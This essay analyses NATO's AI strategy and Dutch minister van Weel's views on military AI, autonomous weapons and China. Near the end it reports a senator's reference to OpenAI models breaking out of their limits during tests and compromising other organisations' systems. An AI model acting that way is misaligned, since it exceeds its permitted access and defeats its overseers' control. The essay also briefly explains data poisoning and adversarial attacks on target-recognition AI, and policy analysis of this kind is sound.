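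The outcome most likely to influence governments is a promise of "measurable steps" to build AI into allied forces through the NATO Defence Planning Process, in which the alliance assigns each member targets for the capabilities it should provide. The published text does not specify the steps or set dates for them.

The biggest new subject in the revision was generative AI, which produces text, computer code, images and audio. Breaking Defense described it as a top priority of the revision, and NATO called it vital to use such technologies, where applicable, "as soon as possible". They fit awkwardly with the 2021 principle of reliability, which requires an "explicit, well-defined" use for each application, because the revision describes the newest models as "multi-purpose". NATO can still define and test each use separately, but it left the principle unchanged and did not explain how to apply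 it to a model that staff may use for almost anything.

Judging by the published texts, the revision appears to be a gradual shift from ethical norms to operations, although Akilli reads it as a decisive one. Adoption was already the second aim in 2021, and the six principles still apply.

### The 24-month limit

Allied leaders endorsed a Rapid Adoption Action Plan at their summit in The Hague in June 2025. Under the plan, according to NATO's summary, allies aim to adopt new technological products generally within 24 months. Governments are to buy faster and accept more risk when buying, and they may share market research. NATO is to help by testing products and creating approval standards that other allies can trust. "We are in what we call a tech race," Jean-Charles Ellermann-Kingombe, NATO's assistant secretary general for innovation, told Euronews (2025).

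A NATO official defended the 24-month limit as realistic in UK Defence Journal's *NATO says 24 month rapid tech adoption target is achievable*. The limit is fairly loose, because a footnote to the package that leaders endorsed in Ankara in July 2026 lets the timeline vary with a product's maturity and nature. It is also not short by the standards of AI, since NATO revised its strategy only 20 months after ChatGPT was released. The plan covers all new technology, so an ally can make progress under it without adopting any AI. In the Ankara package, NATO reports that pilots of a product catalogue and a network of test ranges are under way, but it doesn't say how many products reached the armed forces in time.

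Faster purchasing could also make interoperability worse, since each ally still buys through its own procedures. Approval standards are the main safeguard against this. An army that accepts another's test results saves time and is more likely to end up with a compatible product. The review board's certificate for responsible AI could have helped with this, but NATO did not issue it.

### How far the allies had converged by late 2026

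At the end of November 2026, the 2024 revision was still NATO's most recent AI strategy, but its policies on digital systems contain newer commitments on AI. On 18 November, NATO (2026) released a strategy for communication networks such as 5G and satellite links, which are meant to support AI-based command.

The Alliance Digital Strategy of January 2026 matters more for interoperability. In it, NATO promises to accelerate the wide use of AI in its own digital services and calls for standard labels and metadata. The strategy is advisory for member states but becomes mandatory when they connect to the shared networks that NATO uses for consultation and operations. This gives NATO more leverage than anything in its published AI strategies, because an ally that ignores the rules may be unable to take part. But the rules mainly govern connections, security and data handling, so Lynch's two models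 could comply with all of them and still contradict each other.

Outside assessments describe NATO as having many plans but unfinished standards. A 2025 CEPA report found a "Say/Do" gap. NATO had announced strong initiatives on data sharing and interoperability but needed to carry them out faster, despite its members' protectionist tendencies. *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* (Kunertova, 2026) recommends that NATO develop AI skill standards for commanders and operators, and a code of conduct for dealing with technology companies. Lynch said that commercial satellite data still entered NATO's intelligence systems "mostly through exceptions and workarounds". He expected the next three years to decide whether the allies would agree on AI standards before the technology outpaced them. None of these sources measures convergence, but Lynch's testimony carries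 particular weight because officials seldom publicize shortcomings in their own field.

The allies have become less certain that they want a common ecosystem in van Weel's sense. The International Centre for Defence and Security argues that European allies must be able to use AI, especially advanced models, in defence without the United States, and should build "an entire European AI ecosystem". European systems would then have to remain compatible with American ones. *AI and Allied Defence*, a paper by the Central European think tank GLOBSEC, identifies the main danger as "unmanaged decoupling", in which NATO pursues interoperability while the EU pursues technological sovereignty, until their systems no longer work together in a crisis.

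## Defending against hostile AI, and the case against strict limits

An army that relies on AI gives its enemies something new to attack, and those enemies can also use AI. The 2021 strategy addresses these problems separately, with its third aim covering the protection of allied AI and its fourth covering malicious use. Van Weel's public arguments were mostly about hostile use, and he warned against rules that might leave the allies unable to defend themselves.

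### Protecting AI systems and protecting societies

In the public summary, NATO expects hostile actors to "exploit defects or limitations" in allied AI and wants to protect it from "interference, manipulation, or sabotage". AI has weaknesses that ordinary software does not. Someone with access to the training images for a target-recognition program could label missile launchers as lorries, and the program would learn the mistake. Someone without that access might still find a paint pattern that makes the program misread a launcher. Ordinary computer security would not catch the paint pattern, because using it does not involve breaking into a computer.

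NATO's main remedy is certification. The allies "should develop" security requirements for AI, including threat analysis methods and audits for "stress-testing", in which testers presumably attack a system on purpose to see how it fails. The allies are also to use AI in their own cyber defence. The summary sets no deadline for the requirements and does not specify who would issue the certificates.

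The summary describes two threats to society, a narrower range than its fourth aim suggests. AI may create weaknesses in critical infrastructure and civil preparedness that an enemy could exploit, and an enemy may spread disinformation about military AI to make the public distrust it. This second threat does not cover disinformation produced with AI. NATO did not point out until the 2024 revision that generative AI can produce realistic content "at near-limitless volume".

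The allies promised to counter disinformation about military AI, where appropriate through "strategic communications", or coordinated public messaging. Some distrust of military AI is well founded, so a ministry rebutting a false story about a drone may be tempted to treat a justified complaint about the same drone as enemy propaganda. As a safeguard, NATO says allies should act within the principles of responsible use, but those principles regulate AI systems and have little bearing on what officials tell the public.

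Van Weel addressed the distrust at the American Enterprise Institute in December 2021. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that he said "We are a trusted user" because all 30 allies subscribe to democratic values. Shared values are some reason to expect good intentions, but they do not show that a given system works or that a given government will use it well. He seems to have recognised this, since at the same event he asked for principles that others could verify.

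### Steam engines and drone swarms

Van Weel also used the event to argue against over-regulation. His argument, as the magazine reported it, runs roughly as follows:

1. AI is a general technology, like steam power or electricity, so armed forces will use it too.
2. Some attacks that use AI can be stopped only with AI.
3. Governments should not adopt rules unless they know they can defend themselves within them.
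4. They should therefore not regulate military AI so strictly that they lose the means to stop such attacks.

He accepted that military AI needs regulation, and he set aside what he called "the killer robot discussion".

The comparison with steam is a good argument against a total ban. AI already sorts images, plans maintenance and filters network traffic, and no government is likely to reserve it for civilians. But the comparison does not help decide which military uses are acceptable. Armies use chemistry to make fuel and medicines, yet almost all states have banned chemical weapons. Armies also use lasers to measure distances, but a 1995 international protocol prohibits laser weapons designed to blind people. Most campaigners for limits on military AI similarly want to ban or restrict autonomous weapons, the subject van Weel left out.

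His example of an attack that only AI can stop was a swarm of drones that find their own way to a city or its water supply. Without AI, he said, "we can't, frankly" defend against them. He was probably right about the main difficulty, which is time. If a hundred drones arrive within minutes, human operators cannot track them all and assign an interceptor to each. Jamming the radio link, a common defence against remotely piloted drones, does little against one that steers itself. AI is likely to be part of a good defence against a swarm, but a city can also protect its water with reserve wells, spare pumps and concrete covers, which limit the damage whatever guides the drones.

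The threat has since become less hypothetical. In *Toespraak minister Brekelmans bij Roundtable REAIM* (Brekelmans 2026), a speech at an international summit on responsible military AI, the Dutch defence minister described Ukraine's attack of 1 June 2025 on Russian bombers. Ukraine had smuggled 117 drones into Russia and trained them with AI to recognise the aircraft. By Brekelmans's account, the drones navigated autonomously, identified their targets and struck them. The attack was close to what van Weel had feared, except that the attacker was a country the allies support and the targets were military.

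It also shows how hard it is to separate defence from attack. Ukraine defended itself by striking air bases deep inside Russia. In *Toespraak staatssecretaris Boswijk bij International Catholic Legislators Network te Rome* (Boswijk 2026), the Dutch state secretary for defence praised AI for letting "a smaller democracy" defend itself against a much larger autocracy. If "defence" covers everything an invaded country does with AI, the need for defence can justify almost any use of AI.

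Van Weel's example supports a much narrower claim. An interceptor guarding a reservoir attacks incoming machines within a limited area. A weapon that searches a town for people to kill poses very different risks, and owning one would not make the reservoir safer. The International Committee of the Red Cross made a similar distinction in May 2021, when it recommended that states prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects nobody can adequately predict, and restrict the others. Under such rules, states could still use AI to defend against drones.

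Van Weel might have replied that the allies also need to deter such attacks. ActuIA reported in 2021 that he thought they would have to defend against and deter an adversary's use of autonomous systems in ways contrary to the allies' values. But a state can deter the use of a weapon without owning one itself, for instance by threatening a conventional response.

The weakest step in van Weel's argument is his warning against over-regulating "if you don't know that you can defend yourself" under the proposed rules. No government knows what attacks it will face in ten years, so one that took this literally could reject almost any limit. He could reasonably make the milder demand that people who propose a rule explain how states could defend themselves while obeying it. The Red Cross proposal would probably meet that demand.

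### China as a rival and a negotiating partner

The argument also assumes that the enemy will have these weapons. If the allies and their rivals all gave up swarms, the allies would need less AI for defence. Whether that is realistic depends largely on China, and van Weel was sceptical of China from the start.

In March 2021, van Weel told Politico that China had "a seamless flow of these new technologies" from private companies to its armed forces. He was "not sure that they're having the same debates" about responsible use, and said they were "definitely not applying our democratic values to these technologies". The Michael Dukakis Institute's *Building the AI International Accord* reproduces the remarks.

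VentureBeat countered that American and NATO officials somewhat exaggerated the threat. It cited a 2019 report by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which estimated that China was spending $2 billion to $8 billion on AI. A US Air Force general had put the figure at $70 billion in a speech the year before. VentureBeat also cited a report that the Pentagon used rivals' progress to scare technology companies into working with it. Officials who want money and cooperation have a motive to prefer the higher figure.

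This weakens the idea that NATO might lose a race, which Stoltenberg raised when he spoke of "authoritarian regimes racing to develop new technologies". It is less effective against van Weel, who had spoken about companies and values, not budgets. The estimates also cover spending on AI in general, not just military AI. VentureBeat itself reported that Baidu, Tencent, Alibaba and other large Chinese companies worked with their government on AI for defence, which supports van Weel's remark about companies. But it also listed American examples of such cooperation, including Palantir's share of an $823 million army contract for data software.

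Van Weel's remark about values proves less than it seems to, because a one-party state that does not apply democratic values to its weapons may still accept limits on them for its own reasons. According to the article that quoted him, China supported a ban on using lethal autonomous weapons, though not on developing or producing them. A country that may build and store such weapons could break a ban on their use at short notice, so the offer gave little protection, though it did give negotiators something to discuss.

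Any agreement would be difficult to verify. Inspectors can count missiles, but a remotely piloted drone may look the same after a software update makes it autonomous. Terrorist groups would not sign. A mutual ban could slow large state programmes, but it would not remove the threat to the water supply that van Weel described.

Governments could start with more modest confidence-building measures, such as exchanging information or giving notice of tests, which let each side keep its weapons and aim to prevent misunderstandings. Specialists were already considering such measures for AI when van Weel spoke to Politico. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, held an event on the subject on 5 March 2021 and published the transcript that year as *Artificial Intelligence and the Role of Confidence-Building Measures*.

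In April 2023, Stoltenberg took up the idea of talks, telling a NATO conference on arms control that the "next step would be to engage with China" on the alliance's principles and perhaps agree "some rules of the road for responsible use", The Japan Times reported. He said his staff were in regular contact with Beijing. No agreement appears to have followed. His emphasis differed from van Weel's two years earlier, because he treated China's different approach as a reason to talk to it. The two positions are compatible, since governments negotiate limits mainly with countries they do not trust.

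### The silence on autonomous weapons

The public summary does not mention autonomous weapons, although they were prominent in discussions before the strategy. C4ISRNET's *NATO tees up negotiations on artificial intelligence in weapons* (2021) describes them as "a key element" of NATO's push on new technology and quotes van Weel as saying that the allies are "in the process of delineating specific technologies". The summary, published six months later, sets no special rules for any particular technology.

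The most likely reason is the split between allies that were developing such weapons, like the United States, and wary ones like Belgium. ITIF's *How to Deepen Transatlantic Cooperation in AI for Defense* (2021), the notice of a think-tank event that March, describes the Pentagon as pushing for as much machine-to-machine interaction as possible and the EU as having resolved to ban "human-out-of-the-loop" weapons. That resolution came from the European Parliament, which cannot bind governments on defence, so the EU's position was softer than the notice suggests. But a NATO text that endorsed or rejected these weapons would still have given at least one ally a reason to object.

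NATO counted autonomy as a separate technology from AI and planned a strategy for each, so the drafters could simply have left the subject for later. The unpublished full text may also cover it.

The six principles cover every type of AI application, including weapons. How much they restrict a weapon depends on what people can still do once it is running. CEPA's *NATO Must Embrace AI and Autonomous Weapons* distinguishes three degrees of control. People "in the loop" have a great deal of control, people "on the loop" can only abort an action, and people "off the loop" have none. A weapon that nobody can stop is hard to reconcile with the principle of governability, but the principle's wording allows one that an operator can only abort, even if the operator has two seconds to decide.

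This leaves room for very different readings. Belgium could tell its voters that the principles guarantee human control, and the United States could develop a weapon that picks its own targets under supervision. The CEPA article, which favours autonomous weapons, places most of NATO members' current systems towards the end of the scale with more human control. The ambiguity therefore mattered less in 2021 than it will if the allies adopt more autonomous systems.

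### "Accelerate safely"

Van Weel returned to these questions as foreign minister in *How to trust AI on the battlefield* (van Weel 2025), a speech at a conference in Eindhoven on 13 November 2025. He had offered to speak, according to *Minister at Evoluon*, a report by the local university's news outlet, Cursor.

His case for military AI was much the same as in 2021, but he now compared AI to the tank instead of the steam engine. He said Britain and France invented the tank but failed to think through its use, while the Germans worked out how to use it and overran their enemies. This comparison was meant to show that an army that uses AI badly will lose, which is a stronger point than the earlier one, drawn from steam and electricity, that armies may use AI. He called adopting AI "a necessity". As evidence he cited Ukraine, where he had recently seen AI analyse satellite images and help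 to deploy autonomous drones. He also said AI had cut the time Ukraine needs to buy defence equipment from two years to a few days.

Van Weel was still wary of regulation, and complained that Brussels sometimes behaves like "a Silicon Valley of regulation". The Netherlands wanted to "accelerate safely", with "safety belts" that governments could adjust at the European and international levels.

In 2021 van Weel talked about what an enemy might do with AI. In 2025 he also spoke of autonomous systems that might take over critical infrastructure or produce biochemical weapons, and asked, "Are we building something that we will later lose control of?" He acknowledged that democracies can misuse AI too, citing the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which an algorithm wrongly profiled recipients as fraudsters. This acknowledgement is in tension with his earlier claim that the allies are a "trusted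 user". He also now named the United States alongside China as a power that seeks dominance through AI and on which Europe depends.

His firmest condition was that "there must always be interaction between humans and machines", which is stricter than the "appropriate" interaction NATO had asked for in its principle of governability. But "interaction" is still a weak word, because it covers an operator who watches a screen and can press a stop button. He did not say in the speech whether a person must approve each attack. Cursor noted that he gave no concrete answer to the question in his speech's title.

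Afterwards, someone in the audience asked whether the Netherlands was handicapping itself with rules that others ignore. Van Weel said that the alternative was a "race to the bottom". Ethical standards are "what we are willing to fight for", he said, and an army that abandons them has already lost. In 2021, he had wanted to be sure that the allies could defend themselves before they accepted a rule. He can hold both views as long as the standards do little to weaken the allies in battle, but he has not said which should give way if following a rule would mean losing a city's water supply.

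The speech also announced that the Netherlands was working on an international AI strategy, one of the first of its kind. The strategy is meant to connect Dutch policy with diplomacy in the EU, NATO and the UN, according to IO+'s *Netherlands to draft an AI strategy to shape global governance* (2025).

### Van Weel on AI in 2026

Back at the justice ministry, van Weel has dealt with AI mainly as a crime and cyber security issue. In September, in *Antwoord op vragen van de leden Kathmann en Westerveld* (van Weel and Herbert 2026), he and a colleague called AI-made sexual images, particularly of young women, very worrying. Such answers set out the cabinet's position, and civil servants usually draft them, so they are weaker evidence of his own views than his speeches.

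The fullest statement is *Antwoorden Kamervragen over het bericht AI-model Mythos geprezen en gevreesd* (van Weel and Aerts 2026), dated 1 June. Members of parliament had asked about reports that unauthorised people had gained access to Mythos, an advanced model from the American company Anthropic. The ministers replied that attackers can use AI to find weaknesses in software, write code and personalise phishing messages. Defenders can use it to spot abnormal network traffic, check systems automatically and respond to incidents. AI may also sharply shorten the time between the discovery of a weakness and its first use in an attack.

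This applies the drone-swarm argument to computer networks. But when asked whether governments should have access to Mythos so that they could find and repair weaknesses first, the ministers advised restraint. They argued that less advanced models were often good enough and that relying on Mythos would make the Netherlands more dependent on a non-European supplier that sets its own terms. In their view, countering AI required AI, but not necessarily the most powerful model available. The risk is that an attacker with a stronger model may find weaknesses that the defender's model misses.

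The ministers thought it was too early for additional regulatory requirements, because the EU's rules for general-purpose AI models had applied only since August 2025. But they reported that officials were studying how to set up an independent AI safety institute, modelled on the British one.

A Dutch senator has since questioned the assumption that the danger comes from hostile people. *Vragen van het lid Nicolaï* (Nicolaï 2026), a list of questions sent to van Weel and four other members of the government in September, refers to incidents in which OpenAI's models broke out of their limits during internal tests and compromised other organisations' systems. In December 2024 the Dutch intelligence services and the national counter-terrorism coordinator had judged it very unlikely that AI taking control from humans would affect national security, and expected the main threat to come from people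 who deliberately misuse AI. Nicolaï asked whether the government would revise that judgement, and whether the law can deal with a dangerous AI system that no enemy directs. NATO's fourth aim, as worded in 2021, does not cover such a system, because it is limited to malicious use by states and non-state groups.
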